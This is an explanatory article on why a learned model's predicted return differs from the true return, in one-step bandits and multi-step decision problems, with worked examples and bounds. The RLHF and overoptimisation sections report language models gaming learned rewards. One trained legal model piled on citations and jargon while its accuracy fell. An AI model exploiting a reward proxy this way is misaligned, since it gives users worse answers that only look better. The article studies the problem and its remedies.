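# Why the return predicted by a learned model differs from the true return in multi-step problems, and how one-step bandits differ

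## The return a model predicts and the return the world gives

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning about choosing actions to collect reward. An agent (the program that chooses) acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, for each action. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent can improve its policy by trial and error in the environment. It can also fit a learned model, which is a statistical estimate of how the environment responds to actions, and look for a policy that scores well in the model. The score in the model and the score in the environment are different quantities, and how they differ depends on whether an action has consequences beyond its immediate reward.

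### One step: choosing a headline

Suppose a news site uses what it knows about a visitor to pick one headline from the day's list, then records whether the visitor clicks. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats this as a contextual bandit problem with clicks as the reward. Its algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored the visitor's features.

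Problems of this form are contextual bandits. A context x arrives, the agent chooses an action a, and it receives a reward with average r(x,a). The action does not affect which context arrives next. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also gives the examples of choosing which advertisement to place on a web page and choosing which treatment to give the next patient in a clinical trial. Each visit to the web page is a separate one-step problem, even if the site serves a million visitors.

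Whether a real problem has only one step depends partly on how we describe it. If a misleading headline wins a click today but drives the reader away next month, the choice of headline affects who visits later, and the bandit description leaves this out.

### Many steps: moving a robot arm

In controlling a robot arm, most of the problem lies in the later consequences of each action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an arm that repeatedly picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. The state s consists of the current joint angles and velocities, and the action is the voltage applied to each motor. The reward is +1 for each object successfully placed, with a small deduction at each moment for jerky motion. The voltages applied now determine where the arm will be a moment later, and therefore what later voltages can achieve.

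This is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s,a), and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The chapter treats this as a requirement on the state, which has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. Joint angles without velocities would not meet this requirement, since an arm at rest and an arm in full swing can have the same angles.

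An episode is one run through the task, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a policy that finishes sooner scores higher. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent treats every state like a bandit context.

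Discounted problems may never end, but they have an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards well beyond this horizon still contribute to the return. Kearns and Singh (2002) showed in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that the discounted return over the first T steps is within ε of the full return once T reaches (1/(1−γ)) · log(R/(ε(1−γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T is about 920 steps.

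Two further quantities describe what a policy does in an MDP. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward. An arm that has a firm grip on an object is in a state of high value although it has earned nothing yet; the same arm with the object on the floor is in a state of low value. The occupancy d(s,a) is the expected number of visits the policy makes to state s with action a, where a visit at step t counts γ^t. For the arm, it records which postures the policy passes through and how often. Over all states and actions the occupancy sums to 1/(1−γ). (Some authors rescale it to sum to 1. Murphy, for instance, uses an average per step.)

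### What a learned model contains

For the headline problem, a model needs only an estimated reward r̂(x,a), which is the predicted probability that this visitor clicks on this headline. It does not need to predict the next visitor, because the choice of headline does not affect who that will be.

For the arm, a model needs both an estimated reward r̂(s,a) and estimated transition probabilities P̂(s′|s,a). In a small problem, one can estimate the transition probabilities by counting. Jamieson, in a University of Washington lecture on statistical reinforcement learning, gives a simple way to do this, which is to try each action in each state N times and let P̂ be the fraction of tries that ended in each next state. Counting is impractical when the states are camera images or continuous joint angles, so the usual model there is a neural network. Murphy describes training the network to assign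 high probability to the next states and rewards in the recorded data. Both methods fit the model to one transition at a time, and neither checks what happens when many predictions follow one another.

Many predictions in a row are nonetheless what the agent needs. A rollout is a simulated trajectory, and the procedure is short:

1. Start from some state, often one taken from the recorded data.
2. Let the policy choose an action.
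3. Draw a next state and a reward from the model.
4. Treat that predicted state as the current one, and return to the second step.

Only the first prediction uses the real arm's state. Each later prediction takes the previous one as its input, so the fiftieth builds on the forty-ninth.

Agents use rollouts in two ways. In background planning, the agent generates many imagined trajectories and trains its policy on them as if they were real experience. In decision-time planning, it simulates several candidate futures from its current state, takes the first action of the one with the highest predicted return, observes the actual next state, and plans again. Replanning from observed states limits how far an imagined trajectory can stray before the agent corrects it, but the agent still chooses each action by predicted return.

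The attraction of all this is economy. Learning by trial and error alone takes a great many trials: Murphy notes that strong methods of this kind for Atari video games use millions of frames, many days of play at normal speed, where people reach the same level in minutes. OpenAI's robot hand needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and no physical hand could have supplied that. Some trials are dangerous as well as slow, as with a drug or a vehicle. In a model, by contrast, a crash costs nothing. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), describes the learned model as a cheap surrogate for reality that one can reset at will. ("World model" is the current name for a learned model of an environment, though the same article concedes that researchers do not agree on its exact meaning.)

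Some agents now do all their reinforcement learning inside a learned model. DreamerV4, which plays Minecraft, learned its world model from 2,500 hours of video of people playing, paired with their keyboard and mouse actions. Its policy was first trained to imitate those players and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model, without any new real play. Murphy says this worked because the model was accurate enough for training. In such agents, reinforcement learning optimises only the predicted return.

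### The two objectives

The true objective, J(π), is the expected return of a policy π in the real environment. The model objective, Ĵ(π), is the expected return of the same policy in the learned model. The return gap is Ĵ(π) − J(π), which is positive when the model overestimates the policy's return.

In the contextual bandit, let ρ(x) be the frequency with which context x arrives. Then, summing over contexts and actions,

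J(π) = Σ ρ(x) π(a|x) r(x,a)

Ĵ(π) = Σ ρ(x) π(a|x) r̂(x,a)

The two lines differ in one symbol. In both, the policy shows the same visitors the same headlines with the same probabilities, so only the predicted click rates can be wrong.

In the MDP, let d(s,a) be the occupancy of π in the real environment and d̂(s,a) its occupancy in the model, with the same starting states for both. Then, summing over states and actions,

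J(π) = Σ d(s,a) r(s,a)

Ĵ(π) = Σ d̂(s,a) r̂(s,a)

The model's rewards can be wrong, as before, but now the weights on them can be wrong too, because the model's transitions determine which states the simulated policy visits. Wrong weights can make the predicted return wrong even when r̂ = r everywhere.

Suppose the robot arm makes a single attempt to move a wet cup to a tray, with a reward of 1 if the cup ends up there and 0 if it does not. The model predicts a 95% chance that the grip holds, but the true chance is 60%. The predicted return Ĵ is therefore 0.95, while the true return J is 0.60. The model has the correct reward for each outcome but overestimates how often the cup reaches the tray, so comparing predicted and real rewards state by state would not reveal this error.

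### Where the question came from

The idea of trying out actions on an internal model is older than reinforcement learning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* traces it to Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world and use them to test actions in advance. The standard form of this idea in reinforcement learning is Dyna, which Sutton introduced in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990). A Dyna agent acts, records what happened, updates its model, and then learns from several transitions simulated with the model before it acts again. It applies the same learning rule to real and simulated transitions.

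Sutton's test was a 6-by-9 maze with a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. In a companion summary, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, he compared agents that rehearsed 0, 10 and 100 imagined transitions for each real one, averaging over 100 runs. With no rehearsal, the agent learned only one more step of the route on each early trip to the goal. With 100 imagined transitions per real one, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

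The imagined experiences in this experiment were single transitions rather than long rollouts, but the value estimates still depended on the model. Each update moves the estimated value of a state toward the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so an error in one transition spreads over repeated updates to the estimated value of every state that leads to it.

The maze was also an easy test of the idea. Its moves were deterministic and a table could hold all of them, so the model was correct about any move the agent had tried. Sutton then made the model incorrect by closing the short route after 1,000 steps and opening a longer one. Two of his three agents found the longer route after about 800 further steps. The third earned almost no more reward in the 2,000 steps for which he measured it. All three kept updating their models, so a stale model cannot fully explain the failure.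 But the experiment showed that a Dyna agent may take a long time to recover when the world stops matching its model, and Sutton described learned models as often incorrect.

Dyna did not specify how accurate a model has to be. Kearns and Singh gave the first well-known answer in 2002. Their algorithm plans in a partial model, built only from states it has visited often enough to estimate well. To justify this, they proved a "simulation lemma", which bounds the difference between a policy's return in an approximate MDP and its return in the true one.

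### Evaluation and optimisation

There are two things one might want to know about a flawed model, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The first question, about evaluation, is how far Ĵ(π) is from J(π) for a policy π fixed in advance. The simulation lemma bounds this gap, and engineers estimate it when they compare a finished robot policy's simulated and real success rates.

The second question, about optimisation, is how much return the agent gives up by using π̂, the policy with the highest Ĵ, instead of π*, the policy with the highest J. This loss is J(π*) − J(π̂). Both terms are true returns, so the model affects the loss only through the choice of π̂. Jamieson's lecture distinguishes the two questions, stating the simulation lemma for any fixed policy but setting as its goal a bound on this loss.

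A model with larger prediction errors can still lead to a better choice. Suppose headline A has a true click rate of 5% and headline B a true rate of 4%. A model that predicts 8% for A and 7% for B overestimates both by three percentage points but ranks them correctly, so the site shows A and loses no clicks. A second model correctly predicts 5% for A but predicts 5.5% for B. Its largest error is only 1.5 points, but it ranks B first, so the site shows B and loses, on average, one click per hundred visits.

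Optimisation also changes the gap between predicted and true return. Imagine 100 headlines, all with a true click rate of 5%, and a model whose estimates scatter evenly above and below 5%. The model's estimate for a randomly picked headline is right on average, but its highest estimate is almost certainly too high, because that headline was picked for its high estimate. The site loses no clicks by choosing it, since all the headlines are equally good, but it expects more clicks than it gets. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* puts the general point in strong terms, calling a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model". A search for high predicted return will systematically find the places where the model overestimates the return.

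In an MDP the search has more ways to do this, because the arm's policy determines which states it visits as well as which actions it takes. Some of those states may be missing from the recorded data, and there the model's predictions are little better than guesses. Murphy's remedy is to run the new policy in the real environment, add the results to the data, refit the model, optimise again, and repeat. An agent with only a fixed log of past experience cannot do this.

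## Theory of the one-step case, where estimated and true reward can be compared directly

In a contextual bandit, the true objective and the model objective share everything except the reward. Subtracting one from the other leaves a single sum:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ ρ(x) π(a|x) [r̂(x,a) − r(x,a)]

So the return gap is the average reward error, taken over the contexts that arrive and the actions that the policy chooses in them.

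The subtraction is this simple because no action changes ρ(x), the frequency of each context. A log of past visitors is therefore a fair sample of the visitors any new policy will face, though it may lack the headlines that policy would show, which makes their click rates hard to estimate. For the same reason, an error about one visitor doesn't affect the prediction for the next. If the model overrates the chosen headline by two percentage points for a tenth of the visitors and is accurate for the rest, the gap is 0.2 points.

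### Two bounds

If the model's reward is never wrong by more than ε for any context and action, then the gap is at most ε in absolute value for every policy. The gap is an average of the reward errors, weighted by ρ(x)π(a|x). These weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and every error lies between −ε and ε, so the gap does too.

What about the loss from choosing π̂, the policy that looks best in the model, instead of π*, the policy that is truly best? Adding and subtracting the model's value for each policy gives

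J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first and last brackets are each at most ε by the bound just proved. The middle one is zero or negative because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The loss is therefore at most 2ε.

The factor of two in the bound is necessary. Suppose action A is worth 0.52 and action B is worth 0.48, and the model underrates A by 0.02 and overrates B by 0.02. Both now look worth 0.50, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of B loses 0.04, which is 2ε. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a case at the other extreme, in which the model overrates every action by the same constant and the agent loses nothing.

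Neither bound contains a horizon or a transition error. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-term bound on the return gap in MDPs with deterministic transitions. The first term is the largest reward error, ε, divided by 1−γ. The second is proportional to the transition error and has γ as a factor, so setting γ = 0 removes it and leaves ε.

The weakness of both bounds is that ε must cover the model's largest error on any action in any context, so a model that is accurate on average can still have a large ε.

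### The optimizer's curse

In a simple hypothetical case, ten treatments for the same illness each help exactly half of the patients who take them, so every action has a true value of 0.5. A clinic tries each treatment on 25 patients and records the fraction who improve. The standard deviation of that fraction is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.1, and we can treat the errors as normal and independent. The clinic then adopts the treatment with the highest fraction.

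The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The winning record therefore averages 0.5 + 1.54 × 0.1 = 0.654, while the winning treatment still helps half of its patients. The overestimate of 0.154 comes entirely from picking the highest record, as in the example of the 100 equally good headlines.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for equally good options, where the expected overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The overestimate grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly.

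Ben-Haim also proves that the expected overestimate is never negative when the estimates are unbiased. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is at most the true value of j. So the error on i, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the error on j. Because the estimates are unbiased and j does not depend on the noise, the error on j averages zero, so the error on i averages zero or more.

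In a contextual bandit, this overestimation occurs separately in every context. If the clinic had a hundred types of patient and estimated the ten treatments afresh for each type, it would overrate its choice by 0.154 on average for every type. Averaging over many contexts does not remove the overestimate, because the selected errors are positive on average in each one.

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest observed success rate among three equal treatments exceeds that treatment's true rate by 0.085 on average. If the treatments help 40%, 50% and 60% of patients, the average excess is 0.054. The 2006 paper gave the equivalent of 0.022 for this case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed in their correction to a simulation error. The corrected figures show that as the true rates move further apart, the overestimate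 shrinks much more slowly than the chance of a wrong choice. With true rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, the clinic picks the best treatment 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen treatment's success rate by 0.021 on average.

The curse is weaker when the estimates share errors. If one bad assumption raises or lowers all the estimates together, the highest estimate is no less reliable than the others. This is one reason to be careful about applying the figure of 1.54 to a neural network, whose errors on similar actions are unlikely to be independent.

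The clinic can discover its mistake quickly by giving the winning treatment to 100 new patients. The fraction who improve now has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a true rate of 0.5 lies about three standard deviations below the predicted 0.654. The patients have to be new because the treatment won through lucky results among the original 25. Each trial tests the model directly by giving a sample of r(x,a), which is the only thing the model could have had wrong in a bandit.

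Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to correct the estimate before any fresh trial, by mixing it with a prior expectation. If true values vary across actions with mean m and variance v, and the estimates add independent noise of variance s², with both distributions normal, then

expected true value = m + (estimate − m) × v / (v + s²)

For the ten equal treatments, v is zero, so the formula gives an estimate of 0.5 whatever the record. If the true rates varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise, a record of 0.70 would give an estimate of 0.60. When every treatment has had the same number of trials, the correction changes the clinic's estimates but not its choice. If the numbers of trials differ, it can also change the choice, because it adjusts a record from five patients more than one from five hundred.

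Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these distributions. One answer is to estimate v from the spread of the estimates, as a hierarchical Bayesian analysis does. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used such an analysis, as did an overlapping paper that appeared a year later.

### A language model's reply as a single action

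The best-studied modern one-step problem with a learned reward is choosing a chatbot's reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. They then train the language model to write replies that score well. The prompt is the context x, the whole reply is the action a, and the reward model's score is the estimated reward r̂(x,a).

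Writing a reply of hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) can be described as a multi-step MDP. In *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This transition is known exactly, so simulated and real writing reach the same texts with the same probabilities, and all the error is in the estimated reward. We can therefore treat the whole reply as one step without losing anything. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accordingly states that RLHF "is essentially a contextual bandit problem".

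### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the true quality of replies changes as a policy is optimised more strongly against a learned reward model. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at the scale this requires, so they used the score from a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the large model, then optimised replies against the small models and measured both scores.

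They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. To measure how far either method had moved from the original policy, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n−1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true reward, measured from its starting level, followed

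best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

with constants α and β that depend on the reward model. The predicted score kept rising with d. The true score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the selected replies are worse than the original model's ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

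The optimizer's curse can explain why the estimated and true scores separate, but it cannot by itself explain why the true score falls. Under the correction formula above, a higher estimate always implies a higher expected true value, though the increase is smaller than the estimate suggests. Selecting on estimates with independent normal noise would therefore make the true score rise more slowly than the estimated score, but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer replies were better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer replies higher well past the point where length helps.

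Rare replies of this kind make ε large, and best-of-n is good at finding them. A reply that the language model writes once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of appearing among a thousand samples. If the reward model badly overrates that reply, best-of-n will probably choose it.

The 2022 experiment used language models of the GPT-3 series, so we can infer little about current systems from its constants. The general shape has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. More recent evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, which don't need a second reward model to stand in for the true reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that the accuracy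 of best-of-n rises and then falls as n grows. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a legal reasoning model during training. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points.

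The fall does not always occur. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and subsequent fall inevitable, which is too strong because their theorem also allows a steady rise. Which case occurs depends on how true quality varies with the score, especially among the highest-scoring replies.

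The true reward also depends on how the policy is optimised. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a bandit with a single prompt and a policy that gradually shifts probability toward replies that score above its current average. Suppose this policy often writes a mediocre reply and seldom writes the best one. Training on accurate rewards can then make it favour the mediocre reply for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that scores the mediocre reply too low prevents this, so its error makes the true reward rise faster. The 2ε bound doesn't capture this effect because it assumes that the agent has already found the policy with the highest predicted reward.

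Shang and colleagues also show that errors on improbable replies have little effect on such training. Their guarantee requires that the initial probability of the misjudged replies be exponentially smaller the longer training runs. Enough optimisation can therefore still reach those replies, which is consistent with the account of best-of-n above.

### How much more data and caution help

More comparisons make the reward model more accurate, but the gain in true reward grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They derived and then tested a law in which the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller,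 where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When data are the limit, squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the gain by only about 1.4. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) and log M fitted almost equally well (explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variance), while M and √M fitted much worse.

The mathematics here is close to that of the ten treatments. Aouad and colleagues model replies as independent draws from a normal distribution, and the largest of n draws grows roughly as √(2 log n). This growth is a real improvement in the chosen reply when comparisons are reliable, but it is entirely overestimation when they are pure noise.

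A developer can also limit how far the policy moves. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee that replaces the worst-case ε with a correlation. Let k be the correlation between predicted and true reward on the original policy's replies, and measure every improvement in standard deviations over those replies. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/k) × [predicted improvement − √((1−k²) χ²)]

χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. For a single reply, it is the average ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's, taken over the new policy's replies, minus 1. With k = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a predicted improvement of one standard deviation guarantees a true improvement of half a standard deviation. With a larger χ², the same prediction may guarantee no improvement. In the paper's RLHF experiment, unrestrained optimisation cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while optimisation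 with a penalty on χ² raised it slightly, to 16.94.

Other methods make the selection less greedy. Soft best-of-n draws among the candidates at random, favouring high scores. Khalaf and colleagues show that a well-chosen degree of randomness avoids the fall in true reward, but choosing it requires some true scores for calibration. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n on robot-control models with 75 candidates per choice. It found only a modest benefit, and no single setting worked best for both safety and task completion. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of unusual replies, and its accuracy on GSM8K kept rising with n. However, it can also penalise the best reply, which is sometimes an unusual one.

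The most direct remedy is still to collect fresh judgements, as it was for the clinic. The developer gathers new comparisons of the current policy's replies, retrains the reward model and continues training the policy. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total movement d into k such rounds would add β d log k to the final true reward, if α and β stay constant. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

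### When one step is the wrong description

All of this depends on ρ(x) staying fixed. Suppose a video site recommends sensational clips, which 10% of fresh viewers click but only 2% of jaded ones. Fresh viewers make 80% of visits today, so the predicted click rate is 8.4%. After some months of these recommendations, they make only 40% of visits, and the click rate is 5.2%. The model's click rates for both kinds of viewer were correct throughout, but the prediction was too high because it left out the policy's effect on the mix of viewers.

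If ρ_π(x) is the frequency of contexts once policy π has been running for a while, the gap in the long-run click rate becomes

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ ρ(x) π(a|x) [r̂(x,a) − r(x,a)] + Σ [ρ(x) − ρ_π(x)] π(a|x) r(x,a)

The second sum can be large even if ε is zero. A short trial would not reveal it, because the viewers would not have changed yet. In the first week, the site would measure a click rate of about 8.4%, as predicted.

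The one-step description fails for conversations in the same way, because the user's next message depends on the last reply. Laidlaw and colleagues limit their bandit description to single replies and expect it to fail once developers optimise language models over several turns or with tools. For example, a clarifying question answers nothing and may score poorly as a single reply, but the user's response may make the next answer far better. To predict the return of asking it, a model has to predict that response, so the transition no longer consists only of appending the policy's own tokens.

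## Theory of the multi-step case, where the simulated and real trajectories visit different states

Suppose a machine earns 1 for every step it runs. After each step it breaks with probability 0.01, and a broken machine earns 0 forever. The discount γ is 0.99. Someone fits a model to a log of 30 steps that contains no breakdown, which is true of 74% of such logs, so the model's estimated probability of breaking is zero. The model's rewards are exactly right for both running and broken machines.

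The policy is to leave the machine on. In the model it earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, so Ĵ = 100. In reality, the machine is still running at the next step with probability 0.99, so the value V of a running machine satisfies

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

which gives V = 1/0.0199, or about 50.25. The return gap is therefore 49.75, nearly half of the predicted return, although the model contains no reward error at all. In a contextual bandit, a model with no reward error has no gap.

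### Comparing rewards step by step

Comparing simulated and real rewards step by step can make a difference in states look like an error in the reward estimates. Suppose the real machine breaks after its 70th step while the simulated one keeps running. From then on, the model predicts a reward of 1 and the real machine earns 0. The reward estimates appear to be off by 1, but both rewards are correct for their states, because a running machine earns 1 and a broken one earns 0.

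In general, the model's reward at step t is r̂(ŝ_t, â_t), where ŝ_t is the simulated state, and the real reward is r(s_t, a_t). The actions can differ too, because the policy responds to whatever state it sees. To separate the two sources of disagreement, add and subtract the true reward at the simulated state:

r̂(ŝ_t, â_t) − r(s_t, a_t) = [r̂(ŝ_t, â_t) − r(ŝ_t, â_t)] + [r(ŝ_t, â_t) − r(s_t, a_t)]

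The first bracket is reward error, since it compares two rewards for the same state and action. The second is state error. It contains only true rewards and is nonzero only because the two trajectories are in different states. Timor and colleagues split the error this way to prove their bound, and *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) does the same for agents that simulate several steps and then score the final state.

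Averaging over trajectories, discounting and summing over steps gives

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ d̂(s,a) [r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)] + Σ [d̂(s,a) − d(s,a)] r(s,a)

The second sum has the same form as the correction for the video site whose recommendations changed its mix of viewers. For the machine, the first sum is zero, and the second is 49.75 because the occupancy of the running state is 100 in the model and 50.25 in reality.

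One difficulty with this split is that the true reward at a simulated state may not exist. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, gives the example of a simple video game in which a ship fires bullets at targets. A bullseye earns 20 and any other hit earns 10. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch around it, and the patch is too small to show the bullet arriving beneath the target. The model therefore predicts a garbled explosion, an image that the real game never produces. Data from real play can't establish the correct reward for this image, and a reward function that is right about every state that can occur could still assign it any number. For planning, the most useful value is probably 20, because the garbled image stands for a bullseye, but that depends on how this particular model is flawed.

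The split also doesn't show which predictions caused the state error. After 100 steps the real machine is still running with probability 0.37, so the expected rewards differ by 0.63. That difference accumulates over all hundred predictions, each of which misplaces the same 0.01 of probability. To measure how much each prediction contributes to the gap, we need to divide the gap differently.

### Following the model, then the world

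*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) replaces real transitions with simulated ones, one at a time, and tracks how the return changes. We assume for now that the rewards are known, so r̂ = r. Let W_j be the expected return when the first j transitions come from the model and all later ones come from the real environment.

1. With no simulated transitions, W_0 = J. As j grows, W_j approaches Ĵ, because discounting shrinks whatever happens after step j. The gap is therefore the sum (W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + …, in which all the intermediate terms cancel.
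2. W_j and W_{j+1} share their first j transitions. They reach step j with the same probabilities for every state and action, and they have the same expected rewards up to and including that step.
3. They differ in the next transition. For W_{j+1} the model draws the next state, and for W_j the real environment draws it. From there on both follow the real environment, so a next state s′ contributes its true value V(s′), multiplied by γ^(j+1).
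4. Define G(s,a) as the expected true value of the model's next state minus the expected true value of the real next state:

 G(s,a) = Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Then W_{j+1} − W_j is γ^(j+1) times the average of G over the states and actions that the model reaches at step j. The model's occupancy d̂(s,a) is the probability that the model reaches s and a at step j, times γ^j, summed over j. The differences therefore add up to γ times the sum of d̂(s,a)G(s,a) over all states and actions.

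The result is an exact identity:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Σ d̂(s,a) G(s,a)

For the machine, W_j is the return under a guarantee that it will not break during the first j transitions.

| Transitions taken from the model | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.25 |
| 1 | 50.75 |
| 10 | 55.01 |
| 100 | 81.79 |
| 500 | 99.67 |
| all | 100 |

The first guaranteed transition removes a 1% chance of losing a machine with a value of 50.25. This adds 0.01 × 50.25 = 0.5025, or 0.4975 after one step of discounting. Each further guaranteed transition adds 1% less than the one before. The identity sums these contributions. G is 0.5025 for a running machine and the model's occupancy of the running state is 100, so the total is 0.99 × 100 × 0.5025 = 49.75.

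Kearns and Singh stated their simulation lemma as a bound, not as this identity. They proved it by comparing the probabilities of whole paths, after setting aside the paths that cross a very improbable transition. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018) presents the identity as a "telescoping lemma" and credits the style of proof to Kakade and Langford, who compared two policies in one environment in 2002. Recent texts such as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) call the identity itself the "simulation lemma". If the occupancy is scaled to sum to 1, the factor in front is γ/(1−γ) instead of γ.

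The lemma applies to safety costs as well as rewards. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses it to compare a policy's safety cost in simulation with its safety cost in use, and adds a term for the case where the simulator and the real system start from different states. The comparison above doesn't need this term because both trajectories start from the same states.

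### Following the world, then the model

We can also run the argument in the opposite order. Start with the real environment and switch to the model after j transitions. With j = 0 the return is now Ĵ, and as j grows it approaches J. Two neighbouring hybrids reach step j through real transitions, differ in the next one, and then both continue in the model. What they reach is therefore worth V̂, the value function in the model. With

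Ĝ(s,a) = Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) − Σ P(s′|s,a) V̂(s′)

the sum comes to

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Σ d(s,a) Ĝ(s,a)

We call this the world-first form and the earlier one the model-first form. The model-first form weights errors by the simulated occupancy and measures their effect with true values, while the world-first form uses the real occupancy and the model's values.

In the model, a running machine has a value of 100 and a broken one has a value of 0. The real machine has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so Ĝ is 100 − 99 = 1 while it runs. Once it has broken, the model correctly predicts that it stays broken, so Ĝ is 0. The real occupancy of the running state is 50.25, and 0.99 × 50.25 × 1 = 49.75, as before. Each prediction error now counts twice as much, because the model overvalues a running machine, but the errors apply for only about half as many discounted steps, because the real machine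 may already have broken.

The world-first form has an advantage when a model can produce states that never occur. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) states the lemma in this form and cites evidence that models trained on raw images easily generate such "illegal" states. The garbled explosion in the shooting game has no true value, so G is undefined wherever the model predicts it. Ĝ is still defined there because it only requires the image's value under the model.

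### Adding errors in the rewards

If the rewards are wrong too, each form gains one term:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ d̂(s,a) [r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) + γ G(s,a)]

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ d(s,a) [r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) + γ Ĝ(s,a)]

A short proof covers both. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Write this equation once for the model and once for the real environment, and subtract. Leaving out the states and the averaging over actions,

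V̂ − V = (r̂ − r) + γ (P̂V̂ − PV)

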